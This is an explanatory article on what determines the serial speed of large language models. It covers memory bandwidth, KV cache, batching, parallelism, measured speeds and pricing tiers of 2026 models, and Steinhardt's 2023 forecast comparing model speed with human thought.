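# How fast large language models run, and how parallelism could change it by 2030

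## How a model generates text and what sets its speed

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It ordinarily writes one token at a time, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word. Serial speed is the rate at which one user or program receives tokens. It limits how quickly a model can answer a question, reason through a problem or carry out a long task. At 50 tokens per second, a 1,000-word answer takes about 27 seconds, and a programming job that requires a million tokens takes five and a half hours. At 500 tokens per second, the same job takes 33 minutes.

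Serial speed depends on the size of the model, how fast the chips can read it from memory, how many users share the chips, and how engineers divide the model among the chips.

### Prefill and decode

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the data for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, the hardware multiplies that data by large matrices of numbers called weights, or parameters. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. For example, Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights in 80 layers. It is dense, meaning that every token uses every weight.

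A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, which is possible because all of the prompt's tokens are available from the start. That pass also yields the first token of the answer. In decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each forward pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, software uses those probabilities to pick one token, and that token becomes input to the next pass. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) analyses the two stages separately because they behave so differently on the same hardware.

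Decode is serial because each token depends on the tokens before it. Speculative decoding loosens this constraint but does not remove it. A method that needs less compute drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together.

Decoding takes much longer than prefill. The online analysis *How fast can an LLM go?* estimates the time for a request to Llama 3 70B on two Nvidia H100s. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. The prompt and the answer are 1,024 tokens each, and 64 users share the two chips. At the theoretical limit of the hardware, prefill takes 37 milliseconds and each decode step takes 12.75 milliseconds, so the whole request takes 13.1 seconds. Writing the answer takes about 350 times as long as processing the prompt.

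### Why memory sets the pace

During a forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. For Llama 3 70B that comes to 140 billion operations. An H100 can carry out about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. (The data sheet lists twice that rate, but the higher figure applies only to matrices in which many entries are zero.)

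Moving the weights to the chip's arithmetic units takes far longer than the arithmetic itself. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor. The processor also has faster memory of its own, but *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains that this holds only tens of megabytes. A model of many gigabytes cannot stay there between tokens, so the chip has to read the weights from HBM again for every forward pass.

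Operators commonly quantize a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, Llama 3 70B occupies 70 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia gives the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from HBM, as 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. The minimum time per token is then:

70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB per second ≈ 21 milliseconds, or about 48 tokens per second.

Reading the weights takes almost 300 times as long as computing with them. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would be no faster for this user. Halving the weights to 4 bits or doubling the bandwidth would roughly double the speed. Nvidia says its newest GPU, Rubin, reads 19.2 TB per second, which would cut the time to read the same 70 GB to 3.6 milliseconds and allow about 270 tokens per second. Several chips can also split the weights. If eight H100s each hold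 an eighth of them and read at the same time, the read takes 2.6 milliseconds, which allows about 380 tokens per second, not counting the time the chips spend communicating.

This limit largely doesn't apply to prefill, because one read of the weights serves every token of the prompt. For 1,024 tokens on a single H100, the read still takes 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 73, so the arithmetic determines the speed. Pope and colleagues reached 76% of their chips' peak arithmetic rate while processing prompts in large batches, far more than decode reaches for a single user.

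The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to widen further. In 8-bit arithmetic, according to Nvidia's figures, the H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and the newer Rubin about 910.

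These calculations give upper limits, and real systems fall short of them. *LLM inference speed of light* describes a program written for one user at a time that came within about 10% of the limit when running a model of 7 billion parameters on a consumer GPU. With a larger model on an H100, it reached about 75% of the limit. *How fast can an LLM go?* finds that complete serving systems with many users achieve 20% to 50% of what the hardware should allow in most configurations.

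### The KV cache

For a short conversation, most of what a chip reads is weights, but it also reads stored data about earlier tokens. Each layer of a transformer includes an attention step, which compares the current token with all earlier ones. To avoid repeating the earlier tokens' calculations every time, serving software stores two sets of intermediate results, the keys and values, for each token in each layer. This store is called the KV cache. Prefill fills it with entries for the prompt, and every decode step reads it and adds entries for one more token.

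The size of the cache depends on the model's design and the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows that an older model, Llama 2 13B, needs 6.7 GB for a text of 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the memory used by its weights. Llama 3 70B needs less memory per token because groups of eight attention units share one set of keys and values. By the calculation in a later chapter, its cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, or 5.3 GB for about 32,000 tokens. For one user, that adds less than 8% to the 70 GB that the weights occupy.

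When the text is long and the model's design requires a large cache, reading the cache can take longer than reading the weights. *LLM inference speed of light* gives the example of Command-R, a model with 35 billion parameters that does not share keys and values. With weights stored at about 4 bits each and a text of 100,000 tokens, the model must read about 20 GB of weights and 65 GB of cache for each new token, so attention takes about three quarters of the time.

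### Batching

Since a chip's arithmetic units sit idle for most of a decode step, they can process tokens for other users while the same weights pass through. Operators therefore combine many requests in one forward pass, and the number of requests is the batch size. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip or a system produces for all its users together. Batching raises it because the users share the cost of reading the weights. They do not share the KV cache, since each has a different text. How To Scale Your Model expresses this in a formula for the minimum time per decode step:

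time per step = (weights + batch size × KV cache per user) ÷ total memory bandwidth

Applied to Llama 3 70B at 8 bits on eight H100s, with 8,192 tokens of text per user and no allowance for communication, the formula gives these values:

| Batch size | Time per step | Serial speed (tokens/s per user) | Throughput (tokens/s, all users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 ms | 376 | 376 |
| 8 | 3.0 ms | 332 | 2,660 |
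| 64 | 5.8 ms | 172 | 11,000 |
| 256 | 15.4 ms | 65 | 16,600 |

When the number of users rises from one to eight, each user's speed falls by 12% and throughput grows sevenfold. From 64 to 256 users, each user's speed falls by more than 60%, while throughput rises by only half. This tradeoff shifts at around 52 users, where the caches together become as large as the weights. With very short texts, the caches would hardly matter, and serial speed would stay nearly constant as users joined.

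Even then it would not stay constant forever, because each additional user adds arithmetic, and at some batch size the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. *How fast can an LLM go?* puts this point at 295 tokens per forward pass for the H100 at 8 bits. *How To Scale Your Model* gives 240 for the TPU v5e, one of Google's own AI chips, with 16-bit numbers. Beyond that point, a larger batch slows generation for every user and adds little throughput. In practice, memory often runs out first, because the chips must store all of the caches.

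### Three measures of speed

A system can therefore have high throughput and low serial speed, or the reverse. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), from a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, describe one configuration in which raising the serial speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. If an hour of GPU time costs the same in both cases, each token costs about 30 times as much to produce at the higher speed. An operator that sells a fast service at a high price and a slower one at a low price may be running the same model on the same chips with different batch sizes.

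Time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and receiving the first output token. It is mostly prefill and any time spent in a queue, so it depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth, and a high serial speed does not guarantee a short wait. For example, if a user sends a 100,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B on the eight H100s in the table, prefill requires about 40 quadrillion operations. More than half of them are for attention, whose cost grows with the square of the prompt's length. Even at the chips' full arithmetic rate, prefill takes about 2.5 seconds. The answer can then arrive at up to 310 tokens per second, so for a 100-token reply, the wait for the first token would be nearly 90% of the total time.

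If the server still holds the KV cache from an earlier turn of the conversation, it needs to process only the new tokens, and most of this wait disappears. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and Ma and Patterson point out that these hidden tokens delay the first one the user can read. Serial speed determines most of the wait for such models. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens per second takes 40 seconds after prefill to begin its answer.

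Limiting the time to first token can also reduce throughput. In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs under a heavy load of simulated software agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. They varied the size of the pieces the server cut each prompt into, which they treat as a stand-in for how strictly an operator limits the time to first token. With contexts of about 64,000 tokens, the strictest setting produced 2,050 tokens per second, against 5,130 with no limit. At 8,000 tokens, throughput fell by only 15%. They argue that agents gain nothing from a quick first token, since no person is watching, and that operators should not give up throughput to provide it. That is persuasive for long outputs, but an agent that sends long prompts and receives short replies still spends much of its time waiting for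 prefill.

Buyers usually need limits on more than one measure at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can serve within such limits. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, the lowest tier requires 20 tokens per second for each agent and a first token within 10 seconds, while the highest requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. The same hardware can serve many more agents at the lowest tier.

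### Dividing a dense model among chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split them across several. How they split a model determines whether extra chips make each user's tokens arrive sooner or only let the system serve more users.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. One of the matrices in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns. With eight chips, each holds 3,584 of the columns and multiplies the same token's data by them. It then multiplies the result by its share of the next matrix, which gives it a partial answer. The chips add up their partial answers in an exchange called an all-reduce, and each receives the total. All eight chips read their weights at the same time, which cuts the reading time from 21 to 2.6 milliseconds and so shortens the time per token for a single user. In 2022 Pope and colleagues used a form of tensor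 parallelism to run PaLM, a dense Google model with 540 billion parameters, on 64 chips at 29 milliseconds per token, or about 34 tokens per second. The gain is limited because the chips must communicate in every layer, and the time this takes shrinks slowly or not at all as more chips are added.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to successive chips. With 80 layers and eight chips, the first chip holds layers 1 to 10, the second holds layers 11 to 20, and so on. Each chip needs only 2.6 milliseconds to read its ten layers, but it cannot start on a token until the chip before it has finished. A token still takes eight times 2.6 milliseconds, or 21 milliseconds, so a single user gets tokens no faster than with one chip. But eight users' tokens can be in the pipeline at once, each at a different stage, so a token comes out every 2.6 milliseconds. The system produces 380 tokens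 per second, of which each user receives 48. Pipelines also let a large model fit in the chips' combined memory, which matters for some purpose-built chips whose memory is very fast but small.

Data parallelism runs separate copies of the model for different users. If each of the eight H100s holds a full copy, each can produce 48 tokens per second for one user, and adding copies increases the number of users but not the speed each one gets. It also uses memory inefficiently. The weights fill 70 of each chip's 80 GB, and the remaining 10 GB can hold caches for seven users with 8,192 tokens each, or 56 users on all eight chips. A single copy spread over the same chips leaves 570 GB free, enough for more than 400 such users. For this reason, How To Scale Your Model says data parallelism is of little use within a group of chips that serves one model. It becomes useful at a larger scale, because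 once a group of chips runs one copy at the desired speed, an operator can meet more demand by adding more groups.

### Mixture of experts

Most of the largest models now use a mixture of experts instead of a dense design. Schreiber calls this design the standard in *Inference Performance from First Principles*, an analysis from the German company Aleph Alpha. In each layer, many smaller blocks of weights, called experts, replace one large block, and a small routing network selects a few experts for each token. Each token therefore uses only some of the model's parameters, called the active parameters, whereas in a dense model it uses all of them. Active parameters determine most of the work per token, and total parameters determine how much memory the model needs.

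GLM-5, an open Chinese model, has 744 billion parameters. At 8 bits they fill 744 GB, more than nine H100s can hold. But according to SemiAnalysis, generating a token requires reading only about 42 GB of them, less than for Llama 3 70B. A server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, has a combined memory bandwidth of 38.4 TB per second. This allows at most about 900 tokens per second for one user, compared with 52 for a dense model of the same total size.

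At such speeds, the memory-bandwidth limit predicts actual speed less accurately. On a newer server with 64 TB per second, the same calculation gives GLM-5 a ceiling of about 1,500 tokens per second, but the best result SemiAnalysis recorded at 8 bits was 494. SemiAnalysis attributes such gaps to fixed delays, mainly from starting and coordinating thousands of small programs on the GPU for each token. These delays account for much of the time when a token takes one or two milliseconds, but very little of it when a token takes 20.

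A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch than a dense model to use its chips fully, and therefore many simultaneous users. In a layer with 64 experts, of which each token uses two, one user's token requires reading two experts. Eight users' tokens require reading about 14 if the experts are chosen at random, so the first users to join a batch share few of the weights and mostly add to the reading. With 100 users, nearly all 64 experts are in use, and further users add little reading. Even then, each expert handles only about three tokens per pass, far below the roughly 300 needed to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy.

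Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. With eight chips, each holds eight of the layer's 64 experts. If a token uses experts 3 and 40, its data go to the first and fifth chips, and the results come back before the next layer begins. For a single user this saves a little time, because two chips read one expert each instead of one chip reading both, but the other six are idle in that layer. With 100 users all eight chips are busy, and each reads at most eight experts per layer, where a single chip would read about 60. Expert parallelism is therefore mainly useful for holding a very large model and serving many people with it, though under heavy load it also shortens each user's time per token. However, all the chips must exchange data in every layer, and Schreiber notes that at large batch sizes this exchange can take longer than reading the weights.

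## How fast the leading commercial models run in late 2026

The calculations so far depend on a model's size and on how many users share its chips. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its flagship models, and customers cannot see how many other people are in the same batch, so testers send requests over the internet and time the replies. In November 2026, the flagships they timed from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about 45 to 105 tokens per second at standard prices. Some small models run several times faster, and both companies sell faster access to their flagships at a higher price.

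### Measured speeds

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. That month, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, reported a speed of 103 tokens per second on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. "Max" is the highest of the effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. At max effort, the first token of the answer arrived after 232 seconds.

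OpenAI followed on November 17 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers its prices and token use but not its speed. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* listed that model, OpenAI's previous flagship from September, at 45 tokens per second at max effort and 49 at low effort. The first token of the answer took 200 seconds to arrive at max effort and 3 seconds at low effort.

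Figures for other models are a few months older. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article from summer 2026, gives 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's cheaper large model. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked several hundred models by output speed. Mercury 2, which does not write its tokens strictly one after another, was the fastest, and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was fourth. An older small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had the shortest wait for a first token, 0.35 seconds. Both Google models predate the Gemini 4 generation.

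Any company with suitable chips can serve an open-weight model, so the model's speed varies by provider. In mid-2026, Alderson, who writes about software performance, looked up the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such providers. The slowest provider delivered fewer than 30 tokens per second and the fastest delivered 129.

| Model | Date of reading | Output speed (tokens/s) | Wait for first answer token | Source |
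|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max effort | Nov 2026 | 103 | 232 s | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort | late Nov 2026 | 45 | 200 s | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | late Nov 2026 | 49 | 3.1 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5 | summer 2026 | 53 | n/a | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| GLM-5.2, by provider | mid-2026 | under 30 to 129 | n/a | Alderson |
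| HyperNova 60B | July 2026 | 436 | n/a | Artificial Analysis |
| Mercury 2 | July 2026 | 939 | n/a | Artificial Analysis |

### What the measurements include

Artificial Analysis measures both output speed, which is the rate at which tokens arrive once the answer has begun, and time to first answer token, which is the wait before that, including any time the model spends reasoning. It combines them into an end-to-end response time, the number of seconds a model needs to output 500 tokens. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra at max effort takes 200 seconds to begin answering and 11 more to finish, or 211 in total. At low effort it takes 3 seconds to begin and 10 more to finish, or 13 in total. The max-effort response takes 16 times as long, even though the output speed is nearly the same.

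The company repeats its speed tests every six hours, or every 18 hours for models that a newer release has replaced. Several things still make the results hard to compare.

A tester can observe hidden reasoning only as a delay. If Fable 5.2 reasons as fast as it answers, its 232-second wait corresponds to about 24,000 tokens. The same estimate for GPT-6 Astra at max effort is about 9,000 tokens. The two waits look alike, although Fable 5.2 probably generated more than twice as many tokens.

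Server load also affects speed, since a busy operator may put more users in each batch. In the first weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, Artificial Analysis measured the model at 54 tokens per second at max effort, a fifth faster than in late November. It also measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 69 tokens per second. The reading for its successor is 49% higher, but Anthropic claims an improvement of up to 30%, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Load on the days of the tests could explain the difference. A gap of 10 or 20% between two models therefore means little unless it persists over weeks.

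Token counts also differ between models because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The same paragraph may come to 100 tokens for one model and 130 for another, so at equal tokens per second, the second model would take 30% longer to produce it. Testers can correct for this by recounting all the output with one tokenizer, but companies usually advertise speeds measured in their own tokens.

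A measured time to first token applies only to prompts about as long as those tested. In an experiment by the research institute Epoch AI, the wait for Claude Sonnet 5's first token grew from about one second with 50,000 tokens of input to more than 11 seconds with 850,000.

### Faster tiers of the same model

Companies charge developers per million tokens, and they charge more for output than for input. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) lists the model's prices as $8 for input and $40 for output. In fast mode the prices are $16 and $80, and the model generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. At 2.5 times the November reading, it would generate about 260 tokens per second.

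OpenAI offers a larger increase. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that the Ultrafast tier generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard one. Eight times the late-November speed would be about 360 tokens per second. Harris works for Nvidia, which supplies the chips, and "up to" allows for much smaller gains. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the software directory TrustList, lists that model's Ultrafast tier at three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. OpenAI also sells a fast mode between the two, at double the standard price.

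Earlier tiers cost more for the speed they added. Anthropic launched its first fast mode in February 2026. According to Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, it ran Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the normal speed for six times the price, after an initial discount ended.

| Faster tier | Date | Speed gain | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 turbo (Moonshot) | Aug 2025 | 4× (from 10 to 40 tokens/s) | 2× at launch, then 4× |
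| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode | Feb 2026 | 2.5× | 3× at launch, then 6× |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Oct 2026 | up to 8× | for GPT-6.2 Astra: 3×, then 6× from Mar 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | Nov 2026 | up to 2.5× | 2× |

OpenAI served GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at over 1,200 tokens per second in February 2026, but the model does not belong in this table because it is smaller than GPT-5.3-Codex.

*The Economics of LLM Inference* (2026), by the newsletter author mlechner, argues that fast and standard tiers differ in batch size and request priority. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, cutting the batch from 256 users to 64 makes each user's tokens arrive 2.6 times as fast and raises the cost per token by about half. An operator with those costs could charge double the price per token for the faster service and earn more per hour.

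Further gains in speed cost much more. Cutting the number of users from 256 to eight makes each user's output 5.1 times as fast, but each token costs 6.2 times as much. With a single user, the speed is still less than six times that with 256 users, and each token costs 44 times as much. Since no batch size on that system would give an eightfold gain, Ultrafast must start from a slower standard service than the one in the example, or use other methods as well, such as spreading the model over more chips or speculative decoding. Harris credits software improvements that OpenAI developed with the help of its own models, but doesn't describe them.

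These prices don't show what the tiers cost the companies, because a price also depends on what customers will pay and how much capacity is free. Competition may explain the drop in Anthropic's multiple from six to two as much as engineering does.

Customers who can wait pay less. According to TrustList, GPT-6.2 Astra's batch service costs half the standard price. Requests that OpenAI may complete at any time within two hours cost 30% less than standard, and those with an eight-hour window cost 40% less. According to mlechner, companies must own enough chips for their busiest hours, and requests that can wait let them use those chips at night. A token from the same model costs 12 times as much through Ultrafast, at its later price, as through the batch service.

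### How the wait grows with prompt length

A faster tier speeds up decode, but an agent that reads long documents or keeps a long history also waits for prefill. OpenAI charges double for input and 1.5 times as much for output when a request to GPT-5.6, its mid-2026 model family, has more than 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic charges the same per token at any length. This difference led Epoch AI to test whether the waiting times differ too.

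Epoch AI's experiment covered GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. It sent each model prompts ranging from about 50,000 tokens up to 850,000 or 900,000, mostly text from old books, with an instruction to reply with the single word "OK". Epoch AI turned reasoning off and measured the time from sending the request to receiving the first text. Every prompt contained a new 16-digit number after roughly the first 2,050 tokens, which prevented the server from reusing its KV cache for the text after it. Epoch AI sent the requests one at a time, with short and long prompts in random order, so that a busy period would not affect only the long ones. Each model received between 30 and 112 requests.

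Epoch AI then fitted a curve to each model's results:

time to first token = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The first term is a fixed delay, the second grows in proportion to length, and the third grows with the square of length, as the computation for attention does. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted values are 0.6, 11.6 and 10.4 seconds. The squared term accounts for 0.1 of the 1.9 seconds of waiting at 100,000 tokens, and 7.5 of the 18 seconds at 850,000 tokens.

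| Model | Fitted wait at 100,000 tokens | Fitted wait at 850,000 tokens | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 100,000 | Added by 10,000 more tokens at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 11.2 s | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 18.0 s | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 11.5 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 20.2 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

The wait for the GPT models curves upward, while for Sonnet 5 it is very close to a straight line. Three statistical methods with different assumptions about network and queueing delays gave the same result. The evidence for Opus 5 is weaker because its timings were so noisy that the 95% interval for γ runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which includes Terra's value of 8.0. The evidence for a contrast between the companies therefore comes mostly from Sonnet 5.

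Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic's models probably rely less on full attention, in which each token attends to the whole text. Several open models already replace most of their full-attention layers with cheaper kinds. Epoch AI's conclusion is plausible, but timing from outside cannot separate a model's design from how a company serves it. A provider could also flatten the curve by assigning more chips to longer prompts. Later measurements show that the curve can change between releases from one company. GPT-6 Astra still has a large squared term, but GPT-6.1 Sol's is 59% smaller than GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-6.1 Sol takes a second longer than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens and about two seconds less at 850,000.

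The curvature makes little practical difference within today's prompt limit of about a million tokens. Terra is as fast as Sonnet 5 even at 850,000 tokens. The curvature would matter more for longer prompts. Epoch AI extended the curves to 10 million tokens as a stress test, and at that length another 10,000 tokens would add 2.2 seconds for Sol but still 0.13 seconds for Sonnet 5. If the time reflects work done by the chips, long histories would become much more expensive to serve with Sol's design than with Sonnet 5's.

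Long contexts are expensive even at a constant price per token. In an example from Epoch AI, an agent using Opus 5 sends a request with 100,000 tokens that the server has already cached and 1,000 new ones, and receives 1,000 tokens in reply. This costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 cached tokens, it would cost 48 cents, and an agent may send hundreds of such requests in one job. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by default condenses its history before the history reaches 272,000 tokens, which lowers both the cost and the wait but may lose details that the agent needs later.

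### Time to a finished task

Output speed is a poor guide to how long a job takes, because models differ widely in how many tokens they use for the same job. Artificial Analysis runs models on its Intelligence Index, a set of nine benchmarks that includes programming, office work and science. It then estimates the time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's speed.

At max effort, Claude Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens per second and takes 44.1 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra writes 45 tokens per second and takes 19.2 minutes. Multiplying speed by time gives the number of tokens each one uses:

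Claude Fable 5.2: 103 × 44.1 × 60 ≈ 273,000 tokens per task

GPT-6 Astra: 45 × 19.2 × 60 ≈ 52,000 tokens per task

Fable 5.2 generates tokens 2.3 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra but writes more than five times as many, so it takes more than twice as long to finish. To finish as quickly, it would have to run at about 237 tokens per second. Its fast mode could reach that speed, but a task already costs $26.54 at standard prices, against $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. The extra tokens do appear to improve the results, since Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the index and GPT-6 Astra 57, and a user who needs the better result may not benefit from GPT-6 Astra's shorter completion time.

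The effort settings of GPT-6 Astra show the same effect within one model. These are the readings from late November 2026:

| Effort | Index score | Output speed (tokens/s) | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 48 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 47 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
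| Max | 57 | 45 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Output speed hardly changes across effort settings, but the time per task varies sixfold. Going from high to max effort adds two points and more than doubles the time. Switching from max to high therefore saves more time than doubling the output speed would.

New models can also finish sooner because they need fewer tokens or steps. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its coding tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which models operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

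Dividing tokens by speed gives only the time the model spends writing. An agent also runs programs, searches files and waits for people to check its work. In Alderson's rough numbers for one turn of a coding agent, the model writes for 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second, tools run for 15 seconds, and a person reviews the result for 10, for a total of 65 seconds. At 250 tokens per second, the writing takes 8 seconds and the whole turn takes 33, so making the model five times as fast makes the turn only about twice as fast. However fast the model is, the turn would still take at least 25 seconds because of the tools and the review.

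The share of time spent on tools and review depends heavily on the task. Without the human reviewer, the same fivefold increase would shorten the turn from 55 seconds to 23. If a mathematical problem required an hour of reasoning and no tools, the model would finish it nearly five times as fast.

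## A 2023 forecast for 2030: five times human speed, or 125 times at a higher cost

GPT-6 Astra's 45 tokens per second in late November 2026 is close to the speed that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, forecast for 2030. He published the forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, in June 2023, about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. His median estimate was that a language model in 2030 would produce words five times as fast as a person thinks, or about 42 tokens per second. An operator could raise that to 125 times human speed, or about 1,050 tokens per second, by giving up four fifths of its chips' total output.

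### Speeds in April 2023

Lev McKinney ran the speed tests for the forecast in early April 2023. The test asked each model to count from 1 to n, with n ranging from 100 to 1,900 in steps of 100. Because a number can take more than one token, McKinney stopped the model after n tokens and recorded the time. A regression then fitted a straight line to each model's results:

time = fixed delay + time per token × number of tokens

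The fixed delay includes the wait before the first token, so the slope measures only the time per token during decode. For GPT-4, the slope was about 0.12 seconds per token. If each request also had a fixed delay of two seconds, dividing 100 tokens by the total time would give 7.1 tokens per second instead of 8.2.

| Model | Tokens per minute | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
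| GPT-4 | 493 | 8.2 | 370 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,641 | 27 | 1,200 |
| Pythia 12B | 1,801 | 30 | 1,350 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2,659 | 44 | 2,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 4,568 | 76 | 3,400 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 7,040 | 117 | 5,300 |
| Pythia 410M | 11,039 | 184 | 8,300 |
| Pythia 160M | 21,580 | 360 | 16,200 |
| Pythia 70M | 31,809 | 530 | 23,900 |

The Pythia models are a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. McKinney ran them with 16-bit weights on a single A100, the Nvidia GPU that preceded the H100. The chip and software were the same throughout, so the results show how speed depends on model size. Steinhardt found that making a model k times as large slowed it by a factor of about k^0.6, so a model ten times as large ran about a quarter as fast.

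If the time needed to read the weights had determined speed, the larger model would have run a tenth as fast. The small models ran far slower than that time allows. At 16 bits, the 70-million-parameter model occupies 0.14 GB, which the faster version of the A100 can read in 0.07 milliseconds, but each token took 1.9 milliseconds. The 12-billion-parameter model needs at least 12 milliseconds per token and took 33. Fixed delays in the software therefore explain much of why speed fell so gradually as models grew, and extending that trend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters would be risky. Steinhardt thought that better software could double the speed of the 12-billion-parameter model.

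Tracking data from Fabien Roger showed GPT-4 generating about 540 words per minute, or 12 tokens per second, by the week before the forecast appeared. That was nearly 50% faster than in April. The counting test would be less reliable today, because speculative decoding works best on highly predictable text, such as a list of numbers.

### The speed of human thought

Steinhardt puts human thought at 380 words per minute. At four tokens to three words, that is about 500 tokens per minute, or 8.4 per second. So in April 2023, GPT-4 ran at almost exactly human speed and GPT-3.5-turbo at about three times that.

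Steinhardt considered five measures of how fast people handle words. In a 2009 review, Rayner and Clifton gave about 300 words per minute for reading and 160 for speaking, and reported that people can follow speech at two to three times the normal rate, or roughly 400 words per minute. Korba gave two figures for thinking, 380 words per minute for "elliptic" thought and about 4,200 for "extended" thought. Most of the five figures lie between 300 and 400, and Steinhardt chose 380.

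Both figures for thinking come from a 1990 experiment by Korba, described in *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*. Participants solved short verbal problems in their heads and reported the abbreviated inner speech they had used, which gave a word count for elliptic thought. They then expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The word count of the full statement gave a rate of more than 4,000 words per minute.

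The figure of 4,200 is better understood as the number of words a person would need to write down a minute's thought in full, since nobody silently pronounces 4,000 words in a minute. *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016) compared sentences that 20 adults spoke aloud with sentences they produced silently, and found that the silent ones were only slightly faster. This distinction matters for the comparison with language models, which do much of their reasoning in writing. If a model has to spell out steps that a person skips, it may need ten words where the person needs one.

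Newer research also gives lower figures for reading and listening. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* combines 190 studies and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. Brysbaert and Vantieghem's *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (2023) notes that people understand speech rather well up to about 270 words per minute, far below Steinhardt's 400. The study's 94 Dutch-speaking participants talked at 176 to 180 words per minute. With these numbers, the cluster between 300 and 400 largely disappears, and the 380 figure depends mainly on Korba's experiment.

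Much of human thought may not consist of words. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) reviews studies in which a beeper interrupts people at random and they report what was in their minds. In the studies with the most detailed interviews, inner speech occurred in about 20% to 25% of the sampled moments.

Other forecasters have used another number. According to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the compute forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts human speed at about 13 tokens per second. The choice of yardstick changes the result a great deal:

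| Yardstick | Words per minute | Tokens per second | GPT-6 Astra (45 tokens/s) | Claude Fable 5.2 (103 tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
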